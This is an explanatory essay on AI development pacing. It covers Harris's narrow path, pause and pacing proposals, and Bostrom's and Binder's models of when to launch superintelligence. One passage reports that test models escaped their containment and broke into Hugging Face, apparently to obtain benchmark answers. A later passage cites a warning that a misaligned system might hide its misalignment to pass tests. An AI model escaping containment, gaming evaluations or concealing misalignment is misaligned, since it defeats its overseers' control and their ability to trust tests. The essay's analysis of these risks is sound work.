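# Choosing a path through transformative AI: strategies between racing and stagnation, and the commitments they need

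## The two ways to fail and the idea of a path between them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition goes back to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It is based on effects, whereas superintelligence is defined by ability, as AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, borrows a very similar definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Transformative AI*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, also distinguishes effects from capabilities. AI can meet either definition without meeting the other. Cheap systems of middling ability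 could transform an economy by doing most of its clerical work, and a superintelligence that never left its laboratory might not transform anything for a time.

American official documents now use the word differently. President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order uses an existing definition of artificial intelligence for the new term (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*), so an agency that writes about "SI" may mean an ordinary chatbot.

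Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers still do this imperfectly, so people disagree about how fast to build more capable AI, and two opposing fears shape the dispute. The first is racing, in which developers build more capable AI faster than safety work can keep up because each fears that a rival will get there first. The second is stagnation, a delay so long that most people alive today miss the benefits of AI, or nobody ever gets them, while other dangers accumulate. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has both fears. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that failing to build the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless.

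An incident that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed in July 2026 illustrates racing. The company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a benchmark of hacking skill, after reducing the models' tendency to refuse. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models exploited an unknown flaw in a piece of network software and reached a machine with an internet connection. They then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, apparently to find the answers to the test. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a group of agents that is more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That is one executive's forecast, but the incident already shows that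 the models had become skilled enough at escaping to get past the barriers OpenAI had built to contain them.

Racing combines lagging safeguards with a reason to carry on despite them. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies describe one such reason, writing that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Trump expressed the same logic more bluntly in remarks that appear in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*: "Whoever wins super intelligence wins."

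Stagnation can mean that people die waiting for treatments. Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure came just a few years later. The same could happen to many people who fall ill during a delay in AI, since a treatment that arrives in 2035 can't help a patient who dies in 2032. The size of the loss depends on how much AI would have sped up medicine. Amodei expects it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a reader who expects much less will think delay does less harm.

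Delay also affects the chance of a catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples humanity, as McAleese (2022) discusses in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* More time allows more work on alignment. But a well-aligned superintelligence could reduce most other risks, including those from synthetic biology, so delay leaves people exposed to them for longer. McAleese's rule of thumb is that delay tends to lower total risk when the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and to raise it when the risk from AI is relatively low. Suppose ten years of waiting would cut the risk from AI by five percentage points. If the background risk (the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI) is a tenth of a point, the wait adds about one point, so total risk falls. If it is a full point, the wait adds nearly ten, and total risk rises. McAleese also notes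 that a war, or a stock of unused computing hardware that makes later progress more sudden, could raise the danger from AI itself.

### Harris's narrow path

Tristan Harris, a technologist known for his warnings about social media, described a path between two dangers in an April 2025 TED talk. In *The Narrow Path*, his edited text of the talk, Harris (2025) distinguishes what is "possible" with a technology from what is "probable" given its builders' incentives. Social media could have given everyone a voice, but addiction and division were more likely because companies earned money from attention. Harris expects AI to go wrong in a similar way unless the incentives change.

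Harris then draws two axes. The first, which he calls "let it rip", spreads AI's power to everyone. Companies publish their models, governments deregulate, and any sixteen-year-old can download the latest system. Because this power isn't tied to responsibility, the probable outcome is chaos, with floods of faked media, more fraud, attacks on infrastructure and dangerous biology experiments. The second, "lock it down", leaves the technology with a few trusted firms or a state, under heavy regulation. The probable outcome is dystopia, because wealth and power are concentrated in very few hands and an authoritarian government gains the means to watch everybody. Harris asks his listeners whom they would trust with a million times more power than anyone else. He recommends instead a narrow path on which power is "matched with responsibility at every level".

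Harris's first steps along the narrow path are modest. He proposes limits on manipulative AI companions for children and product liability for developers to guard against chaos, and advocacy against pervasive surveillance and stronger protection for whistleblowers to guard against dystopia. Many different societies could adopt all of these measures. Harris shows two bad outcomes and a path between them, but he calls the path "narrow" more as a warning than as a conclusion, since he gives no argument about how wide it is.

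The talk depends more on his reply to fatalism. He argues that developers race because each believes someone else will build the technology anyway, and that if everyone knew that everyone else thought the current course insane, the rational choice would be to coordinate. He cites the treaty against nuclear tests, the restraint on editing human embryos and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as precedents, but concedes that AI is much harder. The states that signed the 1963 test ban gave up tests in the open air but kept their weapons, whereas AI companies would have to give up some of the progress they compete for.

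Shared alarm is enough to slow development if each developer would gladly slow down once the others did. If each would still profit from continuing while the others slowed, they also need a way to check on one another. Events since the talk suggest that the second case is closer to the truth. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 came from rival companies and included several of their chief scientists, so something like Harris's common knowledge existed at least inside the industry. Yet they wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set the pace deliberately.

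### Who holds the power, and how fast it grows

Harris (2025), in his talk *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation*, introduces his two axes with the question of how AI's power will "get distributed in society", and neither axis measures speed. He was still using this frame in March 2026, when he joked in a podcast interview (The Great Simplification, *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript*, 2026) that his organisation had closed because the world had solved everything, including the habit of spreading power without matching wisdom. Most proposals of the past two years instead concern how quickly AI should become more capable.

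The speed of AI development and how centralised it is vary separately. People often confuse them, and Harris makes this easy to do because the second half of his talk is about a reckless race. A government that put all its researchers into one secret project could be centralised and very fast, while a hundred small firms under a common speed limit would be decentralised and slow. Loss of control, which Harris raises as a further problem, doesn't belong to either end of his diagram, because a system that its makers cannot control is dangerous whether few or many people have it.

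The two questions affect each other, because somebody has to enforce a speed limit and whoever does so gains power. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the industry may have to pace development, but wanted this done without "regulatory capture" or the appearance of collusion among the leading companies (ARY News, *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'*, 2026). This is a "lock it down" worry about who would gain power from a remedy for racing. Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would get AI first is also about who holds power, and he uses it as an argument about speed. A plan that slows AI safely may still fail by Harris's standard, and sharing power fairly may do nothing about a race.

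### Correct, narrow, credible

Talk of a narrow path tends to combine three claims, any of which can be true without the others. A path is correct if it is the best course given what is known. It is narrow if few courses end well and small errors in either direction lead to disaster. A commitment to follow it is credible if others have reason to believe it, because those who made it would lose by breaking it, would be seen breaking it, or are unable to break it.

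An example with invented numbers shows how the first two differ. A government must choose how long to delay superintelligence, and the table gives the chance of a good outcome in two imaginary worlds.

| Delay | Forgiving world | Unforgiving world |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 10% |
| 2 years | 88% | 40% |
| 3 years | 90% | 90% |
| 4 years | 89% | 45% |
| 8 years | 80% | 15% |

Three years is the correct delay in both worlds. In the forgiving world, being off by a year loses a point or two, so the path is correct but not narrow, and a rough estimate is enough. In the other world, the same mistake loses 45 or 50 points, so good intentions and approximate knowledge would be close to useless.

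A narrow path also requires more reliable promises, because a small breach is enough to ruin the outcome. With a wider margin, an agreement can still achieve most of its purpose even if some parties cheat a little.

The White House accord of September 2026 shows how a sensible course can lack credibility. Six technology executives, among them Amodei, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, agreed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the document has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". An outside auditor would make a breach easier to see, but a company that dismissed its auditor would face no legal penalty under the accord.

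Other promises are weak because of their wording. A conditional commitment binds only if a stated condition holds, and an escape clause releases the promiser in stated circumstances. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is the company's own belief, which no outsider can inspect.

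### Pause, halt and pacing

Proposals about speed come in three kinds. A pause stops the development or deployment of more capable AI for weeks to a few years, and it is unilateral if one company or country pauses without waiting for its rivals to agree. A halt is meant to last about a decade or more. The campaign group ControlAI advocates one in a plan also called *A Narrow Path*. Pacing limits how fast capabilities grow without stopping their growth.

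In practice, people blur the distinctions between these words. In their statement, the employees asked for the ability to brake. The Decoder noted that the statement contained no call for a stop or a pause, yet the news agency AFP reported it as an appeal to slow the release of the most advanced models. In November, Amodei rejected "stopping or pausing AI development" as infeasible and undesirable. In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, called a pause. Both descriptions are fair, because one company stopped one activity for a while as part of a policy of pacing.

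Until 2026 nearly all of this was hypothetical. In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because the models were too weak to reveal much about how stronger ones would fail. He changed his mind because of the Hugging Face break-in and a sharp acceleration in AI progress since about the summer, which he attributes mainly to AI's growing role in building its successors. On 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders report that the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that they make such decisions without knowing whether other labs keep comparable standards. Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing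 ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*.

The companies agree that AI should go slower, but they haven't agreed on how much slower. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years. The length of the slowdown determines who has to take part. By Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A country with a lead of that size could perhaps slow down briefly on its own, but not for many years. Lifland therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations with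 China over a deal such as Plan A, the AI 2040 project's proposal to reach superintelligence around 2040.

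## Bostrom's calculation of the best time to launch superintelligence

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long a slowdown should last. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate the best delay. His main inputs are how soon people would die without superintelligence, how long they would live if it went well, how likely it would be to kill everyone if launched today, and how quickly safety research lowers that risk.

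Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might live later. He leaves the impersonal view for future work, along with matters he calls "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds. He uses "superintelligence" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) interchangeably, and he treats the launch as a single moment, though he accepts that the real transition may be gradual.

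### The surgery analogy

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation could kill the patient today, but without it a small daily risk adds up until the disease is fatal. The patient might also wait for a better surgeon, but would then run the daily risk for longer. Some critics of AI development compare it to Russian roulette instead, which Bostrom thinks is misleading because it suggests that not playing is safe, when about 170,000 people die every day. He says one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" in answer to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

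His simplest model allows only two choices, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, the average person would live another 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy whenever

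(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means whenever x is below about 97%.

The break-even risk is this high because the gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33%. The break-even risk also depends on who gets the extra years. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, one commenter objected that an elite might keep the treatments for itself. If one person in ten got 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk 77%. If only billionaires benefited, the break-even risk would be close to zero.

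### The timing rule

People could also launch later, after more safety research. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the yearly death rate after a successful launch, p the current risk of catastrophe, and k the yearly rate at which safety research lowers p. Suppose people delay the launch by a very short time, d years.

- With probability m₀d, a person dies during the delay and loses the chance of a long life, which was worth (1 − p)/m₁ years on average.
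- The person gains d years of ordinary life, whatever happens at the launch.
- The risk falls by kpd, which is worth kpd/m₁ years.

The delay stops being worthwhile when the loss equals the two gains. Dividing by d and multiplying by m₁ gives m₀(1 − p) = m₁ + kp, so the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

If the initial risk p₀ is above this threshold, the best time to launch is in ln(p₀/p*)/k years. Otherwise, the best time is now.

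With Bostrom's death rates, m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1400, and a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the threshold is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%, and the wait is about 9.5 years. Bostrom derives the same rule in an appendix by writing expected life-years as a function of the launch date and finding the maximum. His wait is 9.4 years because he converts the 10% yearly reduction into a continuous rate of 0.105, which lowers the threshold to 18.6%. About a fifth of the population dies during the wait in this model, yet waiting raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. If the risk doesn't fall over time (k = 0), the threshold becomes 1 − m₁/m₀, or 97%, as in the simple model.

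The table shows some of Bostrom's waits next to the thresholds that the rule gives.

| Yearly fall in risk | Threshold | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 0.1% | 93.4% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 58.1 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
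| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is fast, the threshold is low but the risk soon falls below it. When progress is slow, waiting adds so little safety that the threshold is high, and the risk may already be below it. For a starting risk of 50% and a constant rate of progress, the longest wait is about 9.6 years, when progress is around 7.5% a year. Below about 2.3% a year, the rule is to launch at once, despite a 50% chance of killing everyone. Pessimism about alignment research is therefore a reason to launch sooner, unless the starting risk is extremely high. This is because the calculation counts only people now alive, nearly all of whom will die within a century if nothing changes.

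So the answer depends heavily on k, and Bostrom doesn't estimate it from evidence. He tries a wide range of rates, including some he calls perhaps unrealistically extreme, to show the space of possibilities.

The model's constant death rate before launch, 1/40 a year, is also questionable. It would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion. The actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day, because most people alive today are decades from death. Far fewer people would therefore die during a short delay than the model assumes. Putting the actual rate of about 0.8% a year into the rule lowers the threshold in the example to about 6% and lengthens the wait to about 20 years. This overcorrects, since the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, but the best wait would still be well over nine years.

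### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three refinements. The first is a discount rate, ρ, of 3%, so that a year of life counts half as much if it comes about 23 years later. This lowers the threshold to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + k), because most of the 1,400 years lie in the distant future and now count for little.

He next supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, so people lose more by waiting. Finally, he allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, so he values each additional year a little less than the one before. In his model, the value of a life grows as its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74, a figure based on research in health economics.

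The next table adds these refinements one at a time. The waits are Bostrom's, and the break-even risks follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Break-even risk for launching now rather than never | Wait if risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year | Wait if it falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 97% | 9.4 years | None |
| With a 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
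| With life twice as good after launch | 72% | 6.7 years | None |
| With risk aversion | 61% | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

An ordinary discount rate more than halves the 97% figure. Bostrom concludes that the refinements change the results but not the basic pattern of modest delays. This is fair if safety improves by 10% a year or more. If it improves by only 1% a year, the best wait goes from zero to 29 years and back to zero, depending on how much people care about the distant future and how good they expect it to be.

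Discounting can lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on how much better life is after the launch. If life is no better than now, impatient people wait longer to protect the years they already have. If it is much better, they launch earlier so that the good years begin sooner. In the 10% example, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years when quality of life stays the same, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years when quality doubles.

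In this example, even an unlimited improvement in quality of life wouldn't justify launching immediately, because a failed launch would destroy the better life as well. The threshold could rise to about 34% at most, which would still mean waiting more than three years.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far, Bostrom has assumed that safety improves at a constant rate and that the system is ready to launch today. His next model drops both assumptions. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system they could deploy. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before launch. He expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can then examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. He expects progress to slow later as the easy problems run out.

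In his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of Phase 2, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. Nearly half the risk is gone after the first 1.3 years. The model still includes discounting, better lives and risk aversion. The best pause usually lasts months or a few years. For example, if the system is ready today with a 20% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years.

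These pause lengths come almost directly from the assumed schedule. Bostrom tests 56 combinations of scenario and starting risk, and a pause is best in 44 of them. In 32 of those, the pause ends exactly when the rate of progress drops, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. This is because, under the timing rule, a slowdown from 25% to 5% a year raises the risk threshold for launching from about 12% to about 37% (ignoring risk aversion), so a system with a 25% risk that was too dangerous to launch is immediately ready. If the productive period lasted four years instead of 1.3, the best pause for a very risky system would be about four years. The recommendation of a brief pause therefore depends on these numbers, unlike the general lesson that a pause is most useful while researchers are learning quickly.

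A short pause can also end in a very dangerous launch. In one scenario, launching a system that is ready today would have a 99% chance of killing everyone. The best pause is 6.3 years, after which the risk is still about 40%.

Bostrom then allows the decision-maker to shorten Phase 1. Suppose a system would arrive in five years, a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and safety improves by 10% a year until it arrives. The best plan is to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. Hurrying through Phase 1 gives up some slow safety progress to reach the fast progress sooner. With a starting risk of 80%, hurrying no longer helps, and the best launch date is three years after the system would have arrived by default. Bostrom summarizes the overall approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

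The approach works only if the developer pauses before launching. A developer that rushes to build the system and then launches at once because a rival is close behind takes on the risk and misses the best period for reducing it. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a frontrunner to pause by using up its lead, since this requires no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months. Amodei puts the usual upper limit of the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months, which is still too short for a 1.3-year pause without the rival's cooperation.

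The best length of pause also depends on the death rate. If a medical breakthrough cut deaths to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch, far fewer people would die during a pause. For a system that is ready today with a 50% risk, the best pause would then grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. Bostrom thinks a sudden change around the arrival of AGI would more likely raise the death rate, through new bioweapons or a major war, which would favour a shorter pause.

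### Launching when the tests come back

The models so far assume that the decision-maker knows how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's last model, the decision-maker knows only that the starting risk is one of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so the tests can expose a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. After each result, the decision-maker revises their estimate of the risk and either launches or keeps working.

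The best policy depends on the test results, so there is no fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Both are small improvements by Bostrom's measure. Across his eight scenarios, the gain in expected value ranges from 0.06% to 3.6%. He attributes the small size of these gains partly to the weak and infrequent tests he assumes.

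The model also assumes that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail tests. In *Full speed ahead!*, an essay on Bostrom and Amodei, the mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment, and that current systems already show the beginnings of such awareness. If the most dangerous systems are also the best at passing tests, good results could bring their launch forward. Bostrom adds the condition that the people in charge must be willing and able to change their plans in response to the results.

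### Badly run pauses

Bostrom warns that a poorly designed pause could be worse than none. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Research may move to less careful developers or less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security would push it into the military. If computing hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, progress afterward could be sudden and more dangerous. Enforcing it could require a powerful apparatus of control, and a temporary pause could become permanent.

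The last danger is endless delay. Anyone who follows the timing rule will eventually launch, because its threshold stays the same from year to year while the risk falls. But Bostrom worries that real decision-makers may not follow it. They may always prefer to launch a little later, like a swimmer at the edge of cold water. Or the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, so that each new group has its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but a single dominant developer or an international body might not have any competitors.

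Bostrom assigns no probabilities to these failures, so we can't weigh them against the benefits in his tables. He also grants that a failed campaign for a pause might still do some good, for instance by increasing funding for safety research. For these reasons, he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Who bears the risk

A heart patient risks only their own life and can refuse the operation, whereas a launch of superintelligence would risk everyone's life, including the lives of people who are young, healthy and unwilling. Under the timing rule, the best launch date for a person depends heavily on how long they have left to live. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a launch in about four months is best for someone with ten years left, while a launch in about 14 years is best for someone with 70 years left.

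Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would launch superintelligence sooner, because people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He considers an opposing view, that years after about seventy add little to a life. The old would then gain little from superintelligence, while the young could lose most of a normal lifespan. Bostrom rejects this view because old age is unattractive today largely due to problems such as illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

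Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objecting that Bostrom leaves the decision about surgery to a utilitarian planner and ignores the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that studying the trade-offs can inform the choice no matter who makes it, and that the processes that settle it will probably not be morally optimal or fully legitimate anyway. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation as advice, but it doesn't answer Häggström's question of who would have the right to act on it.

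Another commenter based an objection on one of Bostrom's footnotes, which lets the risk of catastrophe be read as the share of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, in the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this horrific. Bostrom answered that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading, because the model shows only that life expectancy goes up. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. That may be right, but then expected life-years alone can't settle when to launch.

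### What people value besides life-years

Kulveit mainly objected that people want things the calculation omits, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end and a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people want these things. He said that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thought AI might help people understand the world better than they do now. The wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he had put off. This leaves a large gap, because many people who fear superintelligence fear that it will end the world.

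Häggström doubts that ordinary people would recognise their own preferences in the model. He suspects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He doesn't support this with a survey. But if he is right, acting on Bostrom's tables would mean overriding what people want in the name of what is good for them.

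Other commenters thought the paper considered too few outcomes. Some suggested medical research or preserving brains at low temperature as safer ways to avoid death. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait, but his main results ignore the chance of such progress, which he includes only in the variant where death rates fall. Another commenter feared a future in which a few people use AI to dominate everyone else forever. The models can't represent this, because death is the worst outcome they include.

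Kulveit also expected people to use the paper carelessly, quoting its slogan and surgery analogy to argue for speed, then falling back on its stated limits when challenged. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Häggström blames Bostrom himself, who can answer critics of his conclusions by saying that he only calculated where the person-affecting view leads. In February 2026, the economics blog Marginal Revolution introduced the paper in a post titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence* by quoting its abstract, which opens with the surgery analogy and mentions only afterwards that the analysis takes a person-affecting view.

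Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, attacked that view. He compared it to asking what someone should do if they want to live and don't mind killing others to do so. He argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct. Bostrom had already told Kulveit that he wouldn't defend the view as the correct one, all things considered, but that it might be included in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories share influence over a decision. He replied to Habryka that his own earlier papers had worked out the impersonal view, and that it is useful to see what follows from different ethical positions.

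The argument then turned to what living people care about. Habryka pointed to nuclear waste rules written with future centuries in mind, and said people care strongly, if not very coherently, about the future of humanity. Another commenter replied that falling birth rates, rising emissions and the way people save money all suggest that this concern is weak. The commenter also cited a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

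Even a weak concern for future generations would change many of Bostrom's results. One commenter rebuilt the basic model and assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait before launch grew from eight months to 11 years, while life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. Immediate launch was no longer the best choice in any of the cases in Bostrom's table, and every wait grew by at least four years.

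## What changes when future generations count

Bostrom's rule for the best launch date counts only people alive now, who can't wait long. Humanity as a whole has no such deadline, so someone who also cares about later generations can wait much longer for a safer launch. They still can't wait forever, because humanity could destroy itself in the meantime.

Bostrom (2003) made the impersonal case in *Astronomical Waste*, which starts with the apparently enormous loss from delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. A utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible would seem to have every reason to hurry.

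Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point justifies a delay of 10 million years, and Bostrom thinks the true figure is higher. In the same argument, he notes that someone who counts only existing people should care more about speed.

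The argument requires that a good life counts for about as much in the distant future as it does today. Bostrom allows for some discounting, but an ordinary rate would reverse the result. At 3% a year, each year of delay reduces the future's value by about 3%, so one percentage point of added safety justifies only about four months of delay.

### Background risk against launch risk

*Astronomical Waste* argues that utilitarians should minimise the risk of extinction, but it doesn't specify how long to wait before launching transformative AI. Waiting makes the launch safer but prolongs exposure to other risks. Bostrom's 2026 paper credits a minimal model of this trade-off to Binder (2021). In that model, all that matters is whether humanity reaches a safe future. The background risk is h a year until launch, and a successful launch removes it. The launch itself has a probability p of causing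 human extinction, and safety research lowers p at a rate of k a year.

Suppose humanity delays the launch by a very short time, d years.

- With probability hd, a catastrophe strikes first and wastes a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − p. This costs h(1 − p)d.
- Research makes the launch safer, which gains kpd.

The delay stops being worthwhile when h(1 − p) = kp, so the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

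p* = h/(h + k).

This is the same as Bostrom's rule for existing people, except that it uses the yearly risk of extinction instead of the yearly death rate and assumes no deaths after launch. In his model, the average person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. Humanity might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying out each year, so it can wait longer to launch.

With h = 0.1% and k = 10%, the threshold is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. A starting risk of 50% takes ln(50.5)/0.1, or about 39 years, to fall that far. Waiting that long raises the chance of reaching a safe future from 50% to 95%. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the rule for existing people gave a wait of about nine and a half years.

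A higher background risk shortens the wait. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year. For human-caused risk, they use the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of about 0.1% a year. The table applies Binder's formula to these and other values, with a starting risk of 50% and k = 10%.

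| Background risk per year | Threshold for launching | Best wait | Chance of reaching a safe future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.001% | 107 years | 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 62 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 39 years | 95% |
| 1% | 9% | 17 years | 77% |
| 10% | 50% | None | 50% |

Making the background risk ten times smaller adds at most about 23 years to the wait, so even a very small risk makes it better to launch eventually. A constant risk, however small, will kill everyone in the end, so even a dangerous launch is better than never launching. This conclusion depends on superintelligence being the only way to escape the background risk. If people could bring that risk close to zero by other means, such as disarmament and better defences against disease, they could wait indefinitely. The risk may instead grow during a long wait, for example because the treaty enforcing the wait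 weakens.

Binder's model also explains why governments might launch too soon. A government that fears defeat in a nuclear war may put the yearly risk to its own survival at 1%, and so accept a 9% launch risk, although the best threshold for humanity is 1%. Publishing a new safety technique could then do harm. If the technique cut the launch risk from 20% to 8%, the government would launch when humanity would do better to wait.

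### The unknown speed of safety research

The wait depends just as much on k. With a background risk of 0.1% and a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 11 years if k is 50% a year and about 170 years if k is 1%. If k is below 0.1%, the best choice is again to launch at once.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, without knowing how productive its safety research will be. The numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. At full speed, going from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of losing control. Putting all the company's computing power into safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months.

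That is a fall of about 94% a year, which would shorten the 39-year wait in Binder's model to about two and a half years. So if safety research is that productive, a planner can value future generations very highly and still want only a short delay.

Gan's company can do its safety research first and then repeat the development path it would have followed. Because its computing power quadruples each year, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for capability research that would have taken half of it a year earlier. It can use some of the rest for more safety work. Gan looks for plans that keep the monthly risk near 1% and delay no milestone by more than a year. At the lowest productivity for which this plan meets both conditions, the total risk is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. If productivity is below 57% of Gan's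 central estimate, no plan can meet both, and the regulator has to accept more danger or more delay. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would choose the delay.

### Wealth, longer lives and extinction

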